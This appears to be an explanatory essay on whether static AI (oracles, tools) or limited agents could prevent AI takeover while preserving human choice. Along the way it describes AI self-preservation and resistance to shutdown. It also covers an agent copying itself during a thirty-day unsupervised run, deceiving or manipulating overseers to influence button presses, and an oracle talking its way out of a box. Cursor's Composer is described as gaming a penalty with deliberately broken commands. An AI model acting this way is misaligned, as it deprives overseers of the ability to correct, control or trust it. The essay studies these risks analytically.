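# Static versus agentic superintelligence: could an AI that never acts prevent a takeover and leave people free to choose?

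## What a static AI is, and what preventing takeover and preserving choice require

A static AI is a proposed type of AI that takes no actions of its own and does not change itself after its developers build it. People would consult it, or explore what it holds, and then act on their own decisions. The leading AI companies are mostly building agents instead, which pursue goals in the world by themselves, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

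The choice between the two matters most for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing such systems until several conditions are met, uses a similar definition, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Supporters of static designs hope that a system that never acts will be unable to seize control, and that people who only receive information from it will go on making their own decisions. But such a system may also be unable to stop anyone else from seizing control.

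### Agents, and why many goals point toward power

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent as having beliefs about the external world and goals in it, and leaves open whether a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent. If it must, static superintelligence is impossible. Tarsney expects developers to build agents in any case, because a system that carries out plans unaided can replace human labour. A language model on its own is not much of an agent, but a developer can turn it into one with a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and may carry out what it suggests. The user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and the code executes the plan and returns the results to the model.

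The worry about agents rests largely on an idea called instrumental convergence. Some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means, even without malice. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is the standard statement of the idea. An agent whose goal reaches some way into the future can do more to achieve it if it is still running later, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It will also do more for its present goal if it still has that goal next year, so it has a reason to resist anyone who wants to change the goal. It has reasons to acquire resources and information too, because they help with most goals.

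In a toy case, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and later choose between outcomes B and C. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to think any of the three is more likely to be its favourite. The probability that the agent must stay on to get its favourite is therefore 2/3, and it rises to *n*/(*n* + 1) with *n* outcomes open to a running agent. Tarsney also assumes no knowledge of the agent's goals in a formal treatment, which draws the agent's utility function (a number for each outcome) at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, and examines which goals such an agent would probably pursue.

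Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal to some extent, but that this is often little help in predicting what an agent will do, because many choices cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction gets stronger when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the situation people fear with superintelligence. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly selected desires and finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping one's present desires.

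Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To support fears of catastrophe, an argument has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad finds none that does. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar objection to the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown, and adds that an existential catastrophe would get in the way of many final goals.

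These criticisms count against anyone who claims that catastrophe is certain, but they do much less to reassure a developer who is about to switch on a particular agent. Thorstad's evidence that current models understand moral limits includes a chat in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused to give every living person tumours in order to speed up cancer research. What a model writes in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do over weeks of unsupervised work. The case for caution requires only a weaker premise, which Tarsney states without endorsing the whole argument: if agents tend to seek power by default, it is hard to be very confident before the first deployment that training has removed that tendency.

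### Four things "static" can mean

The word "static" covers four properties. A system may take no actions and only give its output to a person. It may have frozen weights, meaning that the numbers set during training don't change after release. It may keep no memory between queries. And it may have a fixed purpose, one bounded job that its developers set in advance. Today's chatbots and coding assistants show that a system can easily have some of these properties without the others.

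When a developer sends questions to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, the system has no memory by default. Anthropic describes the interface as stateless, which means the developer's program resends the whole conversation every time, and the earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. With no tools attached, the model only returns text, but it has no fixed purpose and works on whatever the user brings. Developers can also change the memory default, using a beta option that lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation until five minutes after the last request.

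A temporary chat in ChatGPT can use memories from earlier conversations or ignore them, but it saves no new ones in either case, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. In ordinary chats, users can turn on a feature that draws on past conversations to personalise later replies. In agent mode, ChatGPT also takes actions such as navigating websites, filling out forms and running commands in a terminal, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains.

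An AI system can act and learn even if its model's weights are frozen. Most agents built on language models run on frozen weights, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), because continual retraining is costly and complicated. The system in that paper keeps a library of skills outside the model, retrieves a relevant one for each new task, and rewrites the library based on the result. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that similar stores of experience remained useful when the researchers moved them from one model to another, so a system's lessons can still be used after its model is replaced.

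A model can also have a fairly narrow job while its weights keep changing. One example is Composer, which the software company Cursor built to write and edit code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' reactions into a training signal and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. At one point the training process discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor noticed and fixed the problem, but the episode shows that training can teach a model something slightly different from the purpose its developers have set.

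### The three pillars of agency

Agentic AI, like static AI, comes in several kinds. Bengio and colleagues break agency into three pillars, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) restates them with simpler examples.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it favours winning over losing. A model trained only to predict text lacks it, according to both papers, but further training or a scaffold can easily add it. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, which let a system choose its actions well.

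Each pillar is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI confined to a sealed computer has some affordances, because it can influence the people who operate it. Their central claim is that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the danger of humans losing control, so removing any one would deal with most forms of that danger. A brilliant system with strong goals but no way to act would be like a completely paralyzed person. If it had many ways to act but no goals, it would have no reason to act in one way rather than another.

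The four properties of static systems correspond only loosely to these pillars. Taking no actions reduces affordances. A fixed purpose narrows a goal but doesn't remove it. Freezing the weights doesn't by itself reduce goal-directedness, since a frozen chess engine still plays to win. Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal needs some persistent state to keep track of it. Having no memory between queries removes one place to hold that state, but the weights are another, and freezing them would preserve whatever goal training had put there.

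The two most useful properties for comparing whole designs are whether the system acts and whether its purpose is fixed or open-ended. A system's purpose is open-ended if it serves whatever goal its users bring.

| | Fixed purpose | Open-ended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Night watchman | ChatGPT agent |
| Does not act | Scientist AI | Place AI |

The night watchman is a proposed superintelligent agent with one protective job. A self-driving car is a much more modest example in the same cell. Scientist AI would only estimate how probable statements about the world are. Place AI would be a static world of knowledge that people explore for their own purposes. The range of possible goals stays just as wide going down the right-hand column, but people have to pursue those goals themselves.

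### What counts as takeover, and what counts as choice

Takeover means that an AI, or a few people using one, gains control that everyone else can no longer reverse. It can happen in three ways, and a design that prevents one may not prevent the others.

Static designs most directly address the danger that the system itself may take control. But another AI, built by a less careful developer, may also take control, and having a harmless system is not enough to prevent that. Somebody has to notice the dangerous AI and stop it. Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems, so a safe design would not eliminate the unsafe ones.

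The remaining source of risk is the people who use the AI. They could ask a system that never acts to help them design a weapon or plan a propaganda campaign. Bengio and colleagues describe how they could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having external code carry out the answers, and feeding the observations back in. Some people might do this for money or military advantage, and a few because they would like AI to replace humanity. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot deal with this and that laws and treaties are also needed.

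Preventing a takeover would not settle how people live afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's statement lists losses of freedom and control separately from human extinction. This is right, because people could survive in comfort without deciding anything. Human choice has three parts when used as a standard for judging these designs.

People have to make the decisions that shape their future. A superintelligent administrator that ran every economy very well but consulted nobody would not meet this requirement. People also have to decide without being manipulated. If a system chose which arguments each voter saw before a referendum, knowing which would persuade whom, the system would have settled the result even though the voters cast the ballots. And people have to be able to reverse their decisions. Fornasiere and colleagues describe human values as hard to specify, open to revision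 and far from universally shared. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its goals from change. An agent that locked in the values of a single year would deprive people of the chance to think again, even if it had understood those values perfectly.

Preventing takeover and preserving choice can conflict. A guardian AI powerful enough to stop every takeover could also overrule people on other matters. If the AI only advises and leaves every decision to people, they can ignore its warnings.

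### A test case: thirty days unattended

We can compare designs using the example of a company that is about to let a powerful agent run its research for thirty days without supervision. The agent might copy itself to computers elsewhere, and its motive would be ordinary instrumental convergence. Bengio and colleagues suggest that what an agent preserves might be a set of goals, in which case every copy that shares those goals makes them more likely to be achieved. Thirty days is much longer than agents usually work unsupervised today, but Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to take on longer background tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often.

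The company's engineers could learn of the danger from tests before the run, although an agent too weak to win an open conflict would have reason to hide its aims. Outsiders would know only what the company told them. A static AI might estimate the probability that the agent copies itself, if someone who knew the details of the run asked. That estimate could also become outdated. If the company retrained its agent every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, it would produce up to 144 versions in thirty days, and an estimate for the first version would be of little use for judging the last.

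The managers could cancel the run or install a guardrail, a check that blocks an output or action when its estimated risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues propose their predictor for this role and require it to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. A static AI by itself produces only the risk estimate. Someone has to connect that estimate to a switch, and the combined system then intervenes, which the predictor alone does not do.

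Someone has to enforce the block, because managers who want the results may disconnect the guardrail, and a rival company may start the same run without one. Stopping them takes someone with authority over the company, such as a regulator or a court, and stopping a rival abroad takes another government. Timing matters more here than anywhere else in the case. Before the run, enforcement means keeping one company from starting one program. Once a copy is outside the company, shutting down the original no longer ends the danger, and the authorities have to find every copy on machines whose owners may not know it is there.

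## AI that only answers: oracles and tools from 2012, and why tools became agents

In 2012, AI safety researchers were debating two designs that would supply information and leave all action to people. An oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. A tool AI computes options and shows them to a person, who decides and acts. Both designs limit the actions available to a system without limiting its intelligence. Critics doubted that answers from a system far more intelligent than its readers would be harmless. They also expected developers to let their systems act anyway, because systems that act would be worth more money and might learn faster.

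### The oracle and its box

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the oracle, which they define as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They start from the premises that machine intelligence has no obvious limit at the human level and that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future. Restricting such a system to answering questions looks easier than getting its goals exactly right.

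Some of the limits are physical. The operators isolate the computer, giving it no network connection and no machinery to control. Other limits concern information. The operators can restrict the output to short text, withhold data the system doesn't need, and reset it after each answer so that it can't carry a plan from one conversation to the next. They can also run it inside a simulated environment, where it learns little about the real one.

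These limits make an oracle less useful. An oracle that knows nothing about people can't advise on an epidemic, and one whose answers nobody uses is useless. But if an engineer builds a machine from an oracle's blueprint, the oracle has affected the world, just as it would have by controlling a factory. A persuasive enough answer might also lead an operator to let the oracle out of its box. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

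Checking the answers helps with some questions. Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to verify. Finding the factors of a huge number may take enormous effort, but anyone can confirm them by multiplication. When answers are harder to check, the operators can verify a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the answers are bad and the operators check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 5% bad answers and 50 checks, the chance is about 92%. If only one answer in 10,000 is bad, it falls to about 0.5%. Sampling can therefore expose an unreliable oracle, but it is likely to miss one that gives good answers until a question that matters.

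Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) lists further problems that Bostrom raised. A system's concept of "staying inside the box" might change as it learns more about the world. A system scored on correct answers could raise its score by leading its users toward easy questions or by making the world easier to predict. Even an oracle that works perfectly would be "a source of immense power" for whoever operates it, so it would not by itself prevent a takeover by a few people. Bostrom considered an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that its answer would lead to catastrophe. Such an oracle would have to choose its outputs partly by their effects on the world, which would bring back some of the goal-directedness that the design was supposed to avoid.

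*Superintelligence* compares the oracle with three other types. A request to end an epidemic shows how they differ.

| Type | What it does | Given an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | States which vaccine would probably work |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Makes and distributes the vaccine, then stops |
| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-range objectives without further commands | Manages public health indefinitely |
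| Tool | Computes results without having goals of its own | Lists vaccine designs with their estimated effects |

A genie and a sovereign are both agents, and a genie given a broad enough command behaves much like a sovereign. An oracle and a tool look almost identical to a user but differ in how they work internally. The best-known argument about AI that doesn't act was about this difference.

### Google Maps as a model for superintelligence

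Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky thought this plan was extraordinarily dangerous. He put the probability of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

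Karnofsky preferred software like Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. He thought Google Maps has no reason to trick the driver, because nothing in it is trying to get the driver to go anywhere.

Karnofsky described agents and tools as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then executes *A*, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results of *A* and other actions that score well. In most software, the calculation is a separate step in the code, so programmers can choose either second step. Karnofsky also distinguished his tool from the oracles that the institute's supporters had discussed. They imagined an oracle as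 an agent, either hostile and confined to a box or carefully designed to want to help, whereas a tool would have no wants.

Karnofsky anticipated three replies. The first was that superintelligence would come from an AI rewriting its own code, which would make it an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that a tool would need to go out and gather data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and tell its users what else to collect and why. The third was that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky accepted this, but thought that anyone that reckless would not use the institute's theories either, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His tool therefore does not solve the problem of other people's agents.

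### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied the same year. He thought the tool sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. A person can easily understand "Show the user the consequences of this action", but a programmer has to turn it into something a computer can optimise. One attempt would be to make the user's beliefs about the consequences as accurate as possible. Such a program contains a model of the user and chooses what to display by its predicted effect on the user's mind.

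Karnofsky had also sketched his tool as a few lines of code, which went through every possible action, predicted the outcome of each, and reported the best. Yudkowsky objected that no program can go through every possible action. Even a route planner uses shortcuts, and in harder domains the main difficulty is finding a good option. His example was the Rubik's cube. Researchers needed about thirty years, and a cluster of computers running specially written programs, to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. They could easily check what a given sequence of moves would do, but this hardly helped them find a short one. A machine that outdid them would have to do original research and write new programs before it displayed anything. So finding a good plan already takes a powerful search, and removing the final "execute" step does not make that search weaker.

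Explaining the plan is also hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions. If a planning machine proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicted would cure cancer, its users might have no way to confirm how the protein would fold. They could require every plan to be understandable, but would then have to specify what counts as understanding. A program scored on whether its predictions come true may select predictions that come true because people hear them. If it is scored on how good the outcome is, it may select a false statement that leads the user to act well.

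Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also denied that software naturally works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval. But he did not claim that tools and agents were equally dangerous. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, written before his full reply, he had rejected the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent.

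In the comments, the two discussed AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which is far too demanding for any real computer to run. Karnofsky asked whether people could use something like AIXI just for its predictions. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future sensory input, by combining a huge number of programs, and nothing in them marks which part of the computation represents a person or a city. A user could find out what the camera would show next, but would have no obvious way to ask what would happen to people. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software often handles this sort of problem. Drivers can read Google Maps, for example, even though it doesn't think like a driver. Yudkowsky suspected that Google Maps was too simple to settle the matter. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms,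 and its output would be considerably harder to explain.

Bostrom's 2014 book extends Yudkowsky's point about search. Capable software may plan its own search, including what data to gather and how much computing power to use. If it looks for whatever makes success most likely, it could arrive at a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing the people who might interrupt. Bostrom thought it might then be better to build an agent openly, so that its programmers could see which criteria determined its output. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the same debate, describes a milder version. Suppose someone asks a tool for the most effective plan that stays within their resources. The tool is one of those resources, and it may be better at carrying out the plan than anything else they own. An honest answer could then be that the user should turn the tool into an agent.

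The value of separating planning from execution depends mostly on how much the person in between adds. A driver who knows that a bridge is closed can reject a route that crosses it, but someone who approves a thousand-step plan without following it adds mainly delay. Karnofsky was right that execution can be a separate step, and keeping it separate prevents a system from carrying out a bad plan by itself. It gives less protection against a bad plan that looks good, and superintelligent planning would be most valuable for the plans that people are least able to check.

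### How a loop turns answers into actions

Language models made Karnofsky's separation real, because the model itself only produces text. A scaffold turns it into an agent by running a short loop:

1. Put the user's goal, a list of permitted actions and the history so far into a prompt, and ask for the next action.
2. Carry out the action that the model names.
3. Add the action and its result to the prompt.
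4. Repeat until the model replies that it has finished or the budget runs out.

Suppose the goal is to repair a program that fails its tests. The model first replies with a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the error message to the prompt. The model uses that message to propose a change to one line, the scaffold makes the change, and the next round begins. In symbols, if *h*ₜ is the prompt at step *t*, the model *M* gives an action *a*ₜ = *M*(*h*ₜ), the environment *E* returns a result *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ), and the next prompt *h*ₜ₊₁ is *h*ₜ with *a*ₜ and *o*ₜ added at the end.

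*M* stays the same throughout and doesn't need to remember anything between calls, because the growing text holds both the goal and the record of what has happened. Bengio and colleagues point out that a goal needs some persistent state, but that requirement offers little protection here because an ordinary text file can supply the state. A single setting in step 2 can turn a tool into an agent. The person is using a tool if the scaffold shows them each action and waits, but the same model becomes part of an agent if the scaffold proceeds by itself.

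People tend to change that setting once they trust the output. A system administrator who commented on the 2012 debate said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they answered reliably, he gave them the power to act with as little human input as possible. After long experience, he still got surprises. In June 2020, within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's GPT-3, someone connected the model to a command line and tried to make it run autonomously.

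### Gwern's argument that agents win

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had predicted this in a 2016 essay. Gwern argued that the people who build and buy AI would prefer agents because agents are worth more and because the ability to act makes a system more intelligent.

The economic part rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of a job can be made *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. When a person's review takes half the time, *p* is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. As the machine improves, the person accounts for a growing share of the remaining time. High-frequency trading firms can't keep many people in the loop because human review would slow trading too much, so when something goes wrong, as it did at Knight Capital in 2012, losses mount before anyone understands the problem.

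The person may also stop improving the result. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the machine's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern also sees signs that operational pressure is turning pilots in the US military's drone programme, which has struggled to recruit enough of them, into rubber stamps. This matters for human choice as well as safety, because a person who approves every recommendation and has lost the skill to judge them is deciding very little.

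The argument about learning starts from the fact that some data are far more informative than others. For example, a system might have to find a threshold between 0 and 1, learning for each number it sees whether the threshold is higher or lower. If the numbers are random, it needs on the order of 1/*ε* examples to find the threshold to within *ε*. If it can choose each number, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about log₂(1/*ε*) examples. For a precision of one thousandth, it needs roughly a thousand random examples or ten chosen ones. Choosing what to look at is a kind of action, so in this case a system that acts learns much faster.

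Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning. Neural networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to keep computing, and which examples to train on. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself, which exposed it to positions not found in human games. YouTube got its largest improvement in two years when it began choosing recommendations for their effects on what users would do later, instead of just predicting the next video.

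There is also a short proof that agents can't perform worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it can do more when action helps. The proof covers only performance, and it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include paying more attention to one part of a sentence or playing a practice game of Go inside a computer. Neither affects the outside world, so a static AI could come out of a training process full of such actions and still only return text to its users. But it would lose the chance to learn by acting on real people, laboratories and markets. Karnofsky's arrangement, in which the tool proposes an experiment and a person decides whether to run it, keeps some of that learning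 but makes it slower.

Tools and agents may also specialise instead of competing. On this view, most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large fixed dataset, and the agent is a thin layer on top. Language models fit this description fairly well, since GPT-3 learned by predicting text. But much of that text records what people did in pursuit of their goals, so a model can learn a good deal about acting without ever acting itself. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents as a result.

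### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trends. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected AI to develop into a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical research, each doing a bounded job with limited resources and time. He called the result comprehensive AI services. It would be as general as any single superintelligence, because one service would develop new services on request. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler explained that agents in this picture are products people can order for particular purposes, and are not central to it.

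His main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry. But each job ends when the translation is done, and training it for quality and efficiency would direct all of its computation to the text. Any effort it spent on acquiring resources or protecting itself would make it a worse translator. This is a reply to the argument from instrumental convergence, which applies most strongly to agents with long-term goals.

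Drexler used similar reasoning to argue that AI can improve quickly without any system rewriting itself. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and testing the results, and developers can speed up progress by automating these one by one. Finished products, such as a translation service, don't need the ability to do AI research, and developers can test a stable product thoroughly before they release it.

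Drexler also answered the economic argument. Speed matters in tactical decisions, such as steering a vehicle or reacting to an attack, so people will often leave these to machines. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could equally well suggest excellent options, so the people in charge would give up little by keeping the final say. The advice need not be manipulative either. A system can rank possible actions by its estimate of how good the result would be if the client took them. Ranking possible messages by how good the result would be if the client read them would instead reward the system for persuading. Yudkowsky's problem of how to explain the options remains, and Drexler conceded that competition might still favour messages that appeal to people for bad reasons.

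Bostrom had argued against relying on special-purpose software five years earlier, because a modern economy has too many tasks to write a program for each, and many of them would have changed by the time anyone had finished. Drexler's answer is a service that develops other services, though it would itself have to be extremely capable. Other critics thought that a collection of specialised systems would cost too much to develop. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, allowed that services could be safer and easier to control than a general agent, but still worried about malicious people misusing them.

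Drexler largely agreed about misuse. Superintelligent services could build a dangerous agent whenever someone asked for one, and he singled out systems designed to make as much money as possible as a particularly difficult case. He also warned that connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He hoped people would have strong defences by the time such agents appeared, because superintelligent services would come first. His case depends on that order. If capable agents come first, or at the same time, people won't have years of safe superintelligent help to prepare.

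### The record in 2025 and 2026

For a few years after 2020, the leading language models were more general than the advocates of tools had expected and much less agentic than their opponents had feared, so neither camp looked clearly right. A person typed a question, read the answer and decided what to do, roughly as Karnofsky had imagined.

By 2026 the leading companies had added the loop. ChatGPT's agent mode and Cursor's Composer are commercial products that act on a user's behalf. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says companies make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The site also argues that training for effectiveness tends to make models behave more like agents whether or not their developers intend it. The commercial explanation needs less evidence, and Gwern had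 already given it in 2016.

A developer can also set many agents to work on one problem. Suppose 10,000 of them spend 100 hours on a hard mathematics question and produce a proof that a computer can check.

If all the agents run the whole time, they work a total of a million hours, or more than a century. If each agent stopped once an hour for a person to spend one minute reviewing and approving its next step, about 167 people would have to be on duty at all times. If people spent a minute reviewing every minute of work, it would take 10,000 of them. An organisation could afford the hourly reviews, but a minute an hour is not much time to understand original mathematics.

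Even a success like this would not measure what a static design loses, because an oracle could also deliver a proof. The agents would need to divide up the problem, try approaches and build on what worked, but in principle they could do all of this inside a sealed computer that outputs only the finished proof. Its users would not have to trust it, because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. This is Bostrom's favourable case, in which an answer is very hard to find but easy to check. But a sealed computer with 10,000 agents inside is an oracle only from the outside. It contains the kind of powerful search that worried Yudkowsky, and its safety would depend on how well the computer contained the agents.

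Protein design is closer to what Drexler described. Biologists have long used specialised models that take in a description of a target and return candidate structures or sequences. These models have no goals in the world. A general-purpose agent could call on such a model whenever it needed a candidate, so the model would still be useful, but as a component of a more general system.

Gwern predicted what companies would build more accurately than Drexler did. Drexler was right that bounded, specialised systems would remain useful, and that people would order agents as products. He was wrong to doubt that training a single system on a very wide range of tasks would bring much advantage, because developers train the models at the centre of today's agents that way. His expectation that people would keep strategic decisions for themselves has not been seriously tested, since filling out a form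 and repairing a program are both jobs that somebody assigned to an agent.

No one has compared the same model, with the same computing power, when it is free to act and when a person carries out its suggestions. That comparison would show how much is lost by giving up agency. The loss probably varies a great deal with the work. In mathematics it could be close to zero, if the system can search freely before it answers. In biology a person can run the experiments that a static AI proposes, and much of the loss would be time. The loss is greatest where the work depends on speed. In the case of the company that leaves an agent unattended for thirty days, an oracle might explain well how to find a copy that had escaped to other computers, but people would have to follow the instructions at human speed while the copy kept moving.

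## Agents with limits: accepting correction, or doing one protective job, 2012 to 2026

Stopping a fast-moving AI may require a system that can act just as fast, so some researchers keep the agent and try to limit it. Some want agents to be corrigible, meaning that they let their overseers correct them or shut them down. Others would give a very powerful agent one protective job, such as preventing wars and stopping dangerous AI. The two ideas conflict, because an agent that guards the world against takeover has to refuse some orders, including orders to stand down.

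### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea of an agent with no incentive to resist when its programmers try to fix its goals in *Corrigibility* (2015). Such an agent would tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, and would not deceive its programmers. It would repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it built would behave the same way.

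They then studied a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

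Programmers can easily make a simple program stop at the press of a button. This is harder when an agent understands what the button does and can plan around it. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from its normal work and 10 from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. If it behaves honestly, it expects 55 points. If a lie reduces its work score to 95 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 86.5 points from lying, so it lies.

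Making shutdown more attractive creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 200 points, honest behaviour is worth 150. Alarming the programmers would lose the agent the same 5 points, but it might raise the chance that they press the button to 90% and the agent's expected score to 189.5. An agent that can't reach its own button would then have a reason to do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

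The programmers could also add a penalty for deception. Soares and colleagues thought this would leave the incentive in place, so the agent would look for ways to influence people that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. They considered any system that runs such a search dangerous, even if its makers expect the search to fail.

### Utility indifference and its failures

Their main candidate built on an idea from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the guard, but it would have no reason to if it didn't care whether the explosives went off.

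Soares and colleagues produced this indifference with a balancing payment. Let *U*ₙ be the agent's normal goal, *U*ₛ a goal that rewards shutting down, and *a* the agent's first action. The agent scores *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed, *a*].

If work is worth 100 points and shutdown is worth 10, the agent gets 90 extra points when someone presses the button. It expects 100 points either way, so it would not give up even one point to change the odds of a press. It still shuts down after a press, because the 90 points are fixed by then and only *U*ₛ can affect its choice.

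The method fails the fourth condition. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and a version that obeys the shutdown button takes one minute longer to write than a version that ignores it. If the machines kept running after a shutdown, *U*ₛ would fall, but the payment would rise by the same amount. The agent therefore loses nothing by choosing the version that ignores the button, and it saves a minute.

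The second and third conditions also fail, though less obviously. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score if the button isn't pressed would be 10, and the points added to balance the two outcomes would bring its score after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. For the same reason, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads. This is harmless with a coin, but an agent whose programmers tended to shut it down after news it considered good would have an incentive to change the programmers.

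Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem, but the machinery problem looked harder because the compensating reward that causes it is central to the method. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every crane at once could hurt people nearby. They concluded that nobody had a solution, and that failing to make an agent corrigible seemed reason enough to abandon a project.

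### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give an agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot learns something about what the human wants from that decision.

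Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. A perfectly informed human would allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that expects a higher error rate should bypass the human, even though its only goal is to serve that person.

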